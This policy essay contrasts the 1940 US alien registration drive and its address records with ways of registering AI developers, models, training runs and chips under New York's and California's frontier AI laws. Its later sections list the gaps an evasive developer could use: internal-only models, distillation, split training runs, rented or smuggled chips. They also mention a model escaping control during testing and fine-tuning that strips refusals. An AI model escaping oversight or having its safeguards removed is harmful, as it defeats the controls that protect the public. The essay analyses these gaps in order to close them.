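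Officials also relied on people whom immigrants already knew. The Work Projects Administration, a federal jobs agency, had 15,000 teachers working with non-citizens, and they explained the procedure. State education offices asked local superintendents to enlist the public schools. The INS wrote to trade unions, and the IAFF's *Alien Registration Act* records its request to the fire fighters' union for help with publicity. Pittsburgh's mayor proclaimed an "Alien Registration Day" and urged citizens to help their neighbours. In a proclamation filed on 30 November, *Alien Registration* (1940), the Governor of Minnesota called on anyone still unregistered to register before the deadline.

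The six languages of the sample form suited the population fairly well. According to the totals by country in the Seattle Times' *U.S. Has 50,853 Alien Japanese* (1941), 2.2 million people, or 46 per cent of registrants in the continental United States, came from Italy, Mexico, Poland, Russia and Germany. Another 19 per cent came from Canada, Britain and the Irish Free State, and most of them could read the form in English. The 400,000 people from the former Austria-Hungary spoke many languages, only some of which were on the list, and there was no Japanese translation.

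The campaign also had to compete with swindlers. In November, JTA's *Aliens Warned of Prosecution for Failure to Register* (1940) reported that racketeers, most active in New York and Chicago, were taking money from people by promising them exemptions. The racketeers could sell exemptions only if some people were anxious to avoid registering. In the same announcement, Harrison ruled out extending the deadline and promised prosecutions.

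### What the counts measure

The totals in circulation range from about 4.3 million to more than 5.6 million, because they count different things at different dates.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 3.6 million | Officials' forecast of registrations in 1940 |
| 4,741,971 | Registrations in the continental United States, announced on 13 January 1941 |
| 4,921,452 | All registrations as of 31 December 1940 |
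| 5,100,000 | Registrations received, as officials described them in early 1941 |
| 4,280,056 | Non-citizens remaining about two years later, after deaths, departures and naturalisations |
| Over 5.6 million | Everyone who registered between August 1940 and 31 March 1944 |

The first two official totals differ by 179,481. The smaller one, from the Department of Justice (1941), left out Hawaii and the other territories. The Seattle Times story put the number of Japanese non-citizens in Hawaii alone at 40,000, so that omission explains a good part of the gap. Forms that Washington had not yet tallied in mid-January may explain some of the rest.

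The figure of 5.1 million comes from JTA's *Investigation of Alien Registration Delayed to July*. Clerks were still coding and filing the registrations when officials gave this as the number received. The figure is rounded and may include duplicates, so the later count of 4,921,452 is better evidence.

Harrison repeated that later figure in a report to Congress about two years on, when he was Commissioner of Immigration and Naturalization. JTA summarised his arithmetic: 77,339 people had newly registered since the drive, while 718,635 had died, left or become citizens. (The result should be 4,280,156, exactly one hundred more than the total he gave, so somebody probably miscopied a digit.)

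The National Archives' figure of over 5.6 million is a cumulative count of everyone who registered over three and a half years, whether or not they were still in the country. The registration numbers roughly indicate who it includes. The INS reserved just under 5 million numbers for residents, including late registrants, and used about 259,000 for immigrants who registered at consulates before they sailed. Seamen had their own block, as did railway workers who arrived in 1942 and 1943. The 5.6 million figure overstates the response to the 1940 deadline because it includes people who arrived later.

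### Why the totals give no compliance rate

Registrations exceeded the forecast of 3.6 million by about 37 per cent, or by 32 per cent if we count only the continental United States. We can't tell from this what share of non-citizens registered, because nobody knew how many there were.

The 1940 census is little help in checking how complete registration was, because more people registered than it counted as non-citizens. The Census Bureau's *Citizenship Status of the Foreign-Born Population* (1999) gives the number of foreign-born people recorded as non-citizens as 3,479,652. Enumerators failed to record the citizenship of another 834,979. The continental registration total was 136 per cent of the first figure. It was still 110 per cent if we count every unrecorded person as a non-citizen, which surely overstates the number of non-citizens.

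Officials had sometimes used a broader count of non-citizens. Time reported the Justice Department's results alongside a 1930 total of 6,284,613 non-citizens, which included people whose citizenship the census had not recorded. The same method gives 4.3 million for 1940, so a forecast on that basis would have been much closer, though still more than 400,000 too low.

The Department of Justice gave three reasons for the excess: the limits of the census, immigrants the government had no earlier record of, and people whose citizenship was unclear. The first is plausible because census-takers could not check claims of citizenship, while a false statement on the registration form was a crime. The second confirms that the drive reached some people the government had previously missed, but it doesn't show how many the government still missed.

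Because of the third reason, the register contained some citizens. Officials advised anyone unsure of their citizenship to register, and the National Archives notes that the duty applied to such people even if the government later decided that they were American. Married women had particular cause for doubt because, until September 1922, a wife's citizenship generally followed her husband's. A woman born in Ohio who had married an Italian in 1915 could be a non-citizen without ever having left the state. The census table would have missed her because it covers only the foreign-born.

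Suppose that 50,000 of the 4.74 million people on the continental register were citizens. Coverage was then about 99 per cent if the true number of non-citizens was 4.75 million, but about 90 per cent if it was 5.2 million, which would mean half a million people had not registered. Officials would have seen the same total in both cases and been pleasantly surprised by it.

The duty to register also did not apply to every foreigner in the country. The Justice Department exempted short-term Canadian visitors, for example (Just Security, *The Immigration Registration Trap Goes Live*). *Immigration Law and the Myth of Comprehensive Registration* (Morawetz and Fernández-Silber, 2014) argues more broadly that the United States has never had a system that required all non-citizens to register and carry cards. The paper is right about the law, which is a reason not to call the 1940 registration "universal".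 It doesn't show how many of the people required to register failed to do so.

### Late registrants, non-registrants and prosecutions

The government was slow to look for people who had not registered. JTA reported in early 1941 that investigations of suspected fraud and failure to register would not begin on any major scale until July. Officials blamed the unexpected number of forms, which clerks had to file and compare with port-of-entry records before they could identify violations. The government could therefore do little for at least six months to carry out the threat of prosecution that Harrison had made in November.

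Comparing the register with port records was also a weak test. Someone listed in the port records but not on the register might be hiding, or might have died, gone home or become a citizen. People who had crossed a land border without inspection and never registered would appear in neither.

In 1941 the INS set up a Special Inspections Division to find people who had failed to register or to report a move. The FBI also handled some failure-to-register cases, according to the National Archives' *Classification 106*. GAO's history of the programme gives no total for prosecutions of people who never registered. Its conviction figures are for unreported moves, which most federal prosecutors declined to pursue.

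At least one person was convicted of failing to register. He had lived in the United States throughout 1940, and Circuit Judge Gardner wrote the opinion in his appeal in 1945. He was born in the Philippines, then under American sovereignty, so it was far from obvious that he was an "alien". His case fits the testimony of the registration division's director, who told Congress that many of those who failed to register had misunderstood the requirement. The director also called the publicity effective because most non-citizens had registered, but he was judging his own programme and would not have known about people who successfully avoided registering.

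Few people appear to have registered late. Harrison's 77,339 new registrations, which presumably include new arrivals as well as latecomers, amount to 1.6 per cent of the original total. The block of numbers for residents also ran only about 59,000 past the count at the end of 1940, though this is a rough guide because the block had gaps and the 1940 count may include people whose numbers came from other blocks. Late registrations could be few because few people had missed the deadline, or because those who had missed it stayed away for fear of the penalty.

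A better test came in 1951, when resident non-citizens had to report their addresses. Nearly 2.4 million did so, and more than 50,000 of them, about 2 per cent, had no record that the INS could find. Some of these people may have arrived after 1940, or the INS may have lost their files. The test also could not detect people who were unwilling to report.

The records clearly show incomplete coverage only for children. The INS set aside a block of 44,000 numbers for resident children under fourteen, but the National Archives notes that not all children were registered. Some news outlets, including the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, had wrongly reported that these children were exempt.

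### Why so many people registered

Officials introduced the offices, the deadline, the publicity, the penalties and the reassurances at the same time across the whole country, so historians have no comparison that would isolate the effect of any one measure. Good documentary evidence shows that each measure existed, but its effect on turnout has to be inferred, and some of these inferences are better supported than others.

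Registration was slightly faster in the first month than afterwards, which suggests that people were not mainly reacting to the approach of the deadline. By 27 September, 1,386,679 people had registered, according to a wire story reprinted with Reading Eagle's *U.S. Unable to Rid Itself Of Aliens Ordered Deported* (1940). The story called this the first seventy days of the drive, but it was the first thirty-two. About 43,000 people a day registered in that period, making up 28 per cent of the eventual total, against an average of 39,000 a day over the remaining three months. The fixed deadline probably still helped the campaign, because every poster and broadcast could give the same date.

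Children's registration suggests that clear publicity mattered. Parents had the same offices, deadline and maximum penalty for a child as for themselves, but newspapers had misinformed them about children. This is only suggestive, since parents may also have doubted that anyone would prosecute them over a six-year-old.

Convenience is harder to assess. Any post office would supply the sample form, but only 7,500 could complete the registration, and a farm worker might have had to travel far to reach one. The INS later moved registration to its own sixty-seven field offices, but these handled far fewer people, so the change does not show whether millions would have travelled further in 1940.

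Fear of punishment must have led some people to register, since the publicity repeatedly mentioned the penalties. But when most people registered, the government had not yet prosecuted anyone under the new law, and registrants could not know how seriously it would look for those who didn't comply. In hindsight, the risk of being caught in the first half of 1941 was low, but people's decisions depended on the risk they perceived, which no one appears to have measured.

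Many registrants also had something to gain from a clean record. According to Time, about 1,755,000 of them, 37 per cent, had already applied for or taken out citizenship papers. They were probably the easiest group to enrol, because they had chosen to deal with the federal government before the Act existed and a conviction for refusing to register would have hurt their chances of naturalisation.

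People who had entered illegally had the most to lose, and they received mixed messages. Attorney General Robert H. Jackson reassured non-citizens that deportation was not the general aim, and Harrison promised to decide each case on its merits. Solicitor General Francis Biddle said of refugees who had entered illegally, "There is no place for them to go." Almost every European country had stopped taking deportees, and about 2,000 people with deportation orders were stuck in the United States. Yet The Pittsburgh Press reported that deportation was mandatory for anyone who had arrived illegally after 1 July 1924, even if the war might delay it, and that hiding an illegal entry could also bring a $1,000 fine. Someone who had entered illegally could reasonably have decided either to register or not to.

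The Act's other concession to such people was the Attorney General's new power to suspend some deportations. Title II did not oblige him to use this power, and it did not make registration a condition of suspension. The U.S. Committee for Refugees and Immigrants' *A Historical Exploration of Outdated Immigration Laws* (2025) nevertheless describes the power as an assurance given in return for registering, and credits it with making widespread registration possible.

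Most registrants could not have needed the concession. Harrison's report to Congress found that 70 per cent of non-citizens had arrived more than eighteen years earlier, so nearly all of them came before the July 1924 cut-off that The Pittsburgh Press described. Many of the remaining 30 per cent, about 1.3 million people, had entered legally. Suspension may well have persuaded some families with one undocumented parent to register, but it cannot account for a turnout of nearly five million.

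## Which AI developers and training runs a register would miss

In 1940, names and addresses alone were worth collecting, but a list of the largest AI developers adds much less because they are few and already well known. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it exhaustively reviewed seven companies known to have enough hardware and looked only briefly at the rest.

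Outsiders know less about what AI developers do with their computers when a model never leaves the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors provide evidence about a model on sale, but not about one that only employees use. Internal models also tend to run with fewer restrictions. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, in their own research, and may let them write code on company servers or start new training runs. New York's register will list the developer of such a model but need not list the model.

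A government could register models, training runs or chips as well as companies, or instead of them.

| What to register | What identifies it | When it comes into being | Likeliest way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, incorporation record, owners | At incorporation, often years before it trains a large model | Staying below the revenue test, or staying abroad |
| Model | The developer's name for it, or a checksum of its weights | When training ends, and again after each modification | Never releasing it |
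| Training run | Start date, location, planned number of operations | When the computation starts | Undercounting or splitting the run |
| Chip | A serial number built into the hardware | At manufacture | Smuggling, or a sale before the register opened |

### Companies

Fingerprints could still identify a woman who registered in 1940 and then took a new surname when she married. A company has no equivalent of a fingerprint, and it can change its name, merge with a rival or set up a subsidiary for a single training run. New York deals with this by asking for every business name and the main owners, and by adding together the revenue of companies under common control.

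The advantage of registering companies is that officials can contact and fine them. Kwon and Casper show why that matters with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. A company could run a powerful model internally for years before an employee disclosed it or the company released it. New York's register identifies developers, but their quarterly risk summaries give officials little information to follow up on.

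### Models

McKernon and colleagues made the fullest proposal for registering models in 2024. Under their scheme a model would go on the register if it passed any one of four tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words)
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running
- its training used at least 10^23 operations and mainly concerned a high-risk field such as biological weapons, nuclear technology or cyberattack, or the model has shown that it makes such work easier

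New York's combined compute and revenue tests are narrower than McKernon's and cover only general-purpose models. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would enter McKernon's register, but it would not count as a frontier model in New York, however large it was.

The proposed entries are also much more detailed than New York's, covering the model's size, training data, architecture and hardware, the security around its weights and the results of safety tests. To limit paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family and give full details only for the most capable one. They would file a complete new entry when a version exceeded that model by about 20 per cent in size, computing power or data. Because a developer might try to put all its models into one family, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applied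 to any of them.

Under the proposal, the government would fine developers a percentage of turnover and require businesses to check that a model was registered before using it, so an unregistered developer would also lose sales. Some app stores in China similarly demand an algorithm registration number before they list a new app (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*). The city of Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

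Customers cannot check models that developers use only internally. McKernon and colleagues would require registration just before public release, although they accepted that a model could do harm earlier, for example if someone stole its weights or it escaped control during testing. They chose release because earlier entries would be less reliable and would include many experiments that never became products. That was a reasonable trade-off in 2024, but it has become a worse one as companies have started using their strongest models to help build the next ones, because a register triggered by release cannot record that activity.

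Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) propose that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities and uses, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They suggest that companies could include this information in the private reports that New York and California require. Adding the same headings to a register entry would also give the office the models' names.

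China's register shows that model registration can work at scale. By November 2025 it held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, 76 per cent of which had registered only one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before its language model drew worldwide attention. But the register covers services offered to the public, so a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself stays off it. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether officials can verify all the technical detail that companies submit.

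Britain's register has a different purpose, which is to list the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. It had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when registration was voluntary, and about eighty by 2025, after the government made it mandatory for central departments. Bodies that stay off it face no penalty. Some of the growth must come from wider use of such tools, but the slow start is a reason not to rely on voluntary registration.

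A model is harder to identify than a person. The natural equivalent of a fingerprint is a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's weights file. Identical copies give the same code, but even slight further training produces a completely different one. Officials could therefore use checksums to recognise exact copies of a registered model, but not modified versions.

### Training runs

If developers had to register training runs, the government would learn about a model before it existed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, including runs planned for the next six months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an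 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes notices that would serve the same purpose.

A notice of this kind is only as accurate as the company's own count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two stronger kinds of record, both kept by the data centre operator. In the simpler one, the operator logs each job's type, size and project, but a determined operator could probably fake the log because nobody reruns the work. In the detailed one, the operator keeps everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights, so an inspector could check the record by redoing part of the computation. A thief or competitor could use the same record to reproduce the model, so developers have a strong reason to resist handing it over.

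Final training runs also account for only a small part of developers' computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. A register of final runs would have missed about nine-tenths of that spending, including research on how to train the company's next model.

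### Chips and data centres

Chips are the closest equivalent to the people whom post offices fingerprinted in 1940, because each is a separate physical object that can carry a permanent identifier from the day it is made. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed an international register of advanced AI chips, in which manufacturers would mark each chip and sellers would report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed also recording each chip's location and declared purpose. Few factories can make such chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, by a fairly broad definition of "advanced"). This is one reason *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a register as feasible in the near term. Evaders would also find it very hard to build a secret factory.

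There would be more chips to register than there were people in 1940, but the work is easier to automate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its shipments would match the nearly five million registrations of 1940 in about a year and a half.

Officials could catch large-scale diversion by inspecting a random sample of chips, because a frontier run needs so many. Suppose a register lists a million chips and 10,000 of them have secretly gone elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 500 of the listed chips, picked at random, has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on this kind of random audit and would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip.

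A chip register would miss chips made before it opens. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to find existing stockpiles soon, warning that tracking becomes much harder as chips spread among many small buyers. It suggests steering those buyers towards renting computing power from cloud companies. A register also raises privacy objections, though governments could exempt small purchases.

A complete register of chips would not show what anyone was computing with them. A government can fine a company and question its staff, so the company is the right party to register. Its entry should list the large training runs it has started and the frontier models it uses internally. New York's office may already have the power to require this information. Chip records are more useful if kept separately and used to check what the companies report.

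### How many models pass the threshold

New York's and California's threshold of 10^26 operations was high when legislators chose it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first publicly known model above it. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still counted only a few.

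The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) was 7 models above the threshold by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, although its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80. Both are forecasts rather than actual counts, and both leave out models known only to their developers.

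Epoch AI thought such growth could make the threshold hard to operate after a few years. That concern applies to intensive oversight of each model. A simple register of 200 models would be much smaller than China's. A register of companies would grow more slowly than one of models, because a few developers make many of the models.

The threshold also becomes a weaker guide to capability each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses growth rates under which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and its developer would drop below the threshold without giving up any capability. The paper's rates also have chips delivering about 1.37 times as many operations per dollar each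 year, which, combined with the algorithmic gains, makes the same capability roughly four times cheaper annually. Rising budgets push models over the threshold at the same time, so the register can grow while it covers a shrinking share of the models with a given dangerous ability.

Computing power does not consistently predict a model's ability, even among models released in the same year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that xAI's Grok 4 had more initial training than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

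California requires its Department of Technology to review such developments every year, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But a California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

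### Hard cases under the New York and California thresholds

A developer that does not meet New York's definition of a large frontier developer generally does not meet California's either, so it is not subject to California's heavier reporting duties.

A register with a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Safe Superintelligence, the company of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, had no product when the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it in July 2026. The company expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) put the total it had raised at $7 billion. That is fourteen times New York's $500 million revenue threshold, but money from investors is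 not revenue. Nvidia's own revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled the company, which a stake need not allow. Unless Safe Superintelligence's sales have grown very fast, it does not have to register, whatever it trains.

A laboratory that intends to sell nothing until it has built a very powerful system would face no penalty under the Act for hiding a safety incident, even if it were above the compute threshold. McKernon's register would also miss the laboratory until it released something. This is the most serious gap in the thresholds, because such a laboratory has the least contact with outsiders.

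The RAISE Act doesn't cover a foreign company that uses a model only in its own country, because the act requires some link to New York. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights has arguably deployed the model in New York, but the office would struggle to collect $1,000 a day from a firm with no assets there. The 1940 Act registered newcomers at consulates. The nearest equivalent for AI is to put the duty to register on the businesses that bring a foreign model to customers, as China does through its app stores. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

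Splitting a training run between buildings does not change a developer's duty, because the law counts operations wherever they take place, but it can make the run harder to detect. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building exchange data constantly over very fast links. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites' compressed changes are then averaged over an ordinary internet connection.

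Rahman simulated an evader who used only small sites, each with computing power equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations took 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26 took about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model was only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published runs of this type, the largest of which used less than 10^24 operations. Even so, splitting a run to evade New York's registration requirement makes little sense when a company only has to file a form and pay a share of the office's expenses. It would become attractive if governments started to cap or forbid large runs.

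Dividing the work between owners may be simpler. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The combined total is above the threshold. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Neither company has, so the result could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. If the two had planned it together, the state could argue that they were one "group of persons acting in concert", which the Act treats as a person.

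**A model just under 10^26 operations.** Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman quotes, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Brookings has reported a concern that companies will keep their models just below the threshold or arrange their finances to stay under $500 million. Keeping models below the threshold would keep a company off the register only if all its models stayed below, because one model above it is enough. The developer's later fine-tuning also counts toward the total, so a company that released a model at 9 × 10^25 would have little room to improve it.

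Outsiders could not easily tell whether such a model was above the threshold. When Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would mean that GPT-5 used about 1.5 × 10^26. An overestimate of that size would mean that Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, used less than 7 × 10^25.

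A register could miss a model distilled from a stronger one, meaning a model trained on the stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its ability with less computation. The Act counts only the operations used to train the new model, not those used to train the stronger one. A company could therefore use 10^25 operations to copy much of the ability of a model that took 5 × 10^26, and have no duty to register. McKernon's tests would also miss the new model unless it showed one of the listed high-risk abilities. Closing this gap would mean collecting information about capabilities, or having developers of smaller models report which other models supplied their training data.

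A register could miss modified versions of released models. Someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it with 10^23 operations has not used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The original developer stays on the register but may never learn of the new version. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have assigned responsibility for such versions. As the blogger thezvi summarised it in *Guide to SB 1047*, anyone who used more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model would be responsible for the result, and below that the original developer would be. That rule would still leave cheap modifications off any register, and some of them, such as removing a model's refusals, matter more than their cost suggests.

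### Checks that officials lacked in 1940

The census and the port records were weak checks on the 1940 register. AI developers leave more traces than immigrants did, because large-scale training needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers.

Chip sales are the best of these checks. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them. Since September 2026 it has also estimated the computing capacity that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). If a company acquired tens of thousands of chips without registering, the office would have a reason to contact it. Resellers and smugglers weaken this check, and so does renting, because rented chips appear under the cloud company's name.

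If cloud companies had to report their customers' accounts, those reports would reveal a laboratory with money but no sales, which the register would otherwise miss. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the laws California and New York later passed impose duties only on developers. New York's office therefore has no regular source of information on who is renting enough computing power for a frontier run. A customer-identification duty would be the most useful addition to the state's scheme.

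Electricity use shows where the computers are. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. Rahman considers the largest data centres impossible to hide from satellites and grid monitoring. But a run of this size could share a big cloud data centre with ordinary work, and the meter would record only their combined electricity use.

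Staff can report what metering can't detect, including which models a company uses internally. California protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they raise concerns, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. New York's Act has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper caution that such reporting depends on someone inside the company recognising a problem, understanding that it is legally relevant and being willing to risk their career. Reporting should work better for failure to register, which is a simple fact, than for judgements about whether a model is safe.

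### Estimating how many developers are missing

An official can compare two independently made lists of developers to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose the register lists 10 developers, an outside researcher lists 12, and 8 are on both lists. The register then includes 8 of the researcher's 12, or two-thirds. If it includes the same share of all developers, the total is 10 × 12 / 8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different developers between them, so the estimate implies that one more is on neither.

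With numbers this small, a few mistakes can noticeably change the estimate. If the official fails to notice that one company appears under two names, the matches fall to 7 and the estimate rises to 17. If two of the researcher's companies are below the thresholds and so did not have to register, the corrected estimate is 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5. The second kind of error is likely. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations had 33 entries, and Epoch could not confidently exclude another 22 models.

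The calculation also assumes that a developer on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice it is more likely, because a company with a famous product attracts researchers and has lawyers who file forms. Suppose there are 20 developers, of whom 10 are prominent and have a 90 per cent chance of appearing on each list, while the other 10 are quiet and have a 20 per cent chance. On average, each list would hold 11 names and 8.5 would match, giving an estimate of about 14. The estimate would miss about six developers, even though none of them was trying to hide.

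Deliberate evaders distort the estimate further. If the original example also included five developers that keep their models internal, buy chips through intermediaries and never file, the true total would be 20. The estimate would stay at 15 because the lists and the matches would be the same, and coverage would appear to be 67 per cent when it was 50. With fifty such evaders, the estimate would still be 15. The INS's 1951 check had the same weakness because it relied on people who came forward.

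The second list should therefore come from evidence that a developer cannot withhold by staying silent. Chip deliveries and cloud accounts are better evidence than model releases. The researcher must not start from New York's published list, because copying names from it would create matches and make coverage look higher than it is. Once someone has removed the companies below the thresholds, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

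## How the alien address records went out of date, 1940 to 2002

A register that lists everyone can still become useless as people move, leave and die. By the end of 1940, nearly five million non-citizens had registered in the United States. In the winter of 2001–02, federal investigators looked for 4,112 people they believed were in the country and could not find 1,851 of them (45 per cent). Between those dates, Congress tried to keep addresses current by requiring people who moved to send change notices, temporary visitors to re-confirm their address every three months and, from 1951, residents to re-confirm theirs every January. Since the end of 1981, only the change notice has remained.

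### Change notices and quarterly letters in the 1940s

Settled residents had five days to report a move, and *Instructions Given Registered Aliens* told them that every post office had the form. According to GAO, the INS had received about 1.85 million change notices by 1 February 1943. Most people had registered a little over two years earlier, so this is roughly 17 notices a year per hundred registrants.

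An INS survey of the registration division in 1944 estimated that between 5 and 40 per cent of registrants had moved without telling the agency. Of the 4.28 million non-citizens Harrison had counted about a year earlier, that would be between 214,000 and 1.7 million people. Harrison told the Bureau of the Budget in March 1944 that nobody could accurately estimate how many there were.

Enforcement was weak. During 1943 the INS investigated 7,488 people for failing to report a move, referred 4,287 of the cases to federal prosecutors and obtained 19 convictions. Harrison wrote that practically every US Attorney refused to prosecute unless the failure was wilful, and that most had asked the INS not to send them other cases. The Act did not require proof of wilfulness for this offence, but the prosecutors' reluctance is understandable, as many of the offenders had probably just forgotten to post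 a form.

The Act also did not require anyone to tell the registration division when a registrant died or left the country, and many deaths and departures went unrecorded. The 1944 survey concluded that the division could not keep an accurate file of addresses. The INS closed the division on 31 December and sent its files to field offices. While every address card was in one place, a clerk could establish that a person had not sent a notice. Dispersing the files made that much harder, though few people may have noticed at the time.

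Only a year before the survey, the Commissioner had reported that the register had been essential to the nation's internal security. Both judgements could be right, because other agencies had used the register to identify pilots, licensed radio operators and people whose funds the Treasury wanted to freeze. Those searches depended more on occupation and nationality than on address, and people change nationality less often than they move.

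There appears to be no published figure for how many temporary visitors sent the quarterly letters required of them, so we cannot say whether quarterly re-confirmation worked. GAO's history gives figures for change notices, investigations, convictions and annual reports, but not for quarterly letters. The lack of figures suggests that nobody routinely looked for missing letters, though the INS may have kept counts that have since disappeared. Skipping a letter carried no clear penalty until a 1950 regulation made the letters a condition of entry, after which a visitor who missed one could face deportation.

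### January reports, 1951 to 1980

Congress declined to require annual registration in 1940, but in 1950 it introduced an annual address report through the Internal Security Act, a law aimed mainly at Communist organisations. Every resident non-citizen in the country on 1 January had to report an address to the INS. In 1952 Congress extended this duty to temporary visitors and gave non-citizens ten days instead of five to report a change of address. It also doubled the maximum fine for missing either report to $200 and made either failure a ground for deportation.

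JTA's *Aliens and DPs Ordered to File Their 1952 Addresses This Week* reported the Attorney General's reminder that the January report was due even from people who had reported a move during the year. Some displaced persons ("DPs"), refugees admitted after the war, also filed reports every six months. Filing again must have irritated people who had just sent the same address, but the rule made every missing report worth checking.

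The INS put report cards in about 42,000 post offices and advertised the reporting requirement every year on radio and television and in bus, railway and airline terminals. The Post Office cancelled stamps with a reminder that aliens must report their addresses during January. When INS staff compared the first reports, from 1951, with central records, they found what GAO calls a fairly high incidence of non-compliance and sent at least 120,000 cases to field offices. Some of those people had presumably died or left. Still, after one January of reporting the INS had names to investigate, while the 1944 survey had produced only a percentage somewhere between 5 and 40.

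GAO charted a rounded total for each year of the programme. The table lists those totals in order, assuming that the number never fell from one year to the next. That assumption fits the totals GAO gives for 1951 and 1980.

| Years | Reports received each year, in millions |
|---|---|
| 1951–1960 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 2.9, 3.0 |
| 1961–1970 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2 |
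| 1971–1980 | 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.4 |

We cannot tell from the rise whether compliance improved, because the number of people required to report was also growing and no independent count of them exists for each year. But the annual requirement was still bringing in millions of reports after thirty years.

The programme may also have encouraged naturalisation, a side effect the INS welcomed. The *Annual Report of the Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1953) listed it among several causes of a rise in naturalisations, along with a new immigration law and the end of racial barriers to citizenship. A yearly reminder that they were not citizens could plausibly have led some people to naturalise, but the INS did not try to separate the causes.

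Abe Zeid came to the United States from Russia in 1913, aged five, and did not register in 1940. In October 1958 he was testifying before a grand jury on another matter when a juror asked why he had never become a citizen. Zeid answered that he had not realised until about 1950 that he wasn't one. He registered that same day. A jury in Pittsburgh later convicted him of wilfully failing to register and of failing to report his address in 1958. He received five months in prison and a $1,000 fine for the first offence, and a concurrent thirty days and a $200 fine for the second.

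In *United States of America v. Abe Zeid* (1960), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld both convictions. On the address charge, the government relied on a certificate stating that officials had searched the files and found no report from Zeid. The same court had held in 1955 that such a certificate was not enough by itself when the defendant testified that he had filed his card. Zeid lost because he never claimed to have filed one. A missing report could therefore justify an investigation, but someone willing to testify that they had mailed the card might escape conviction. Officials did not find Zeid through the register either. He had stayed off it for eighteen years and gave himself away.

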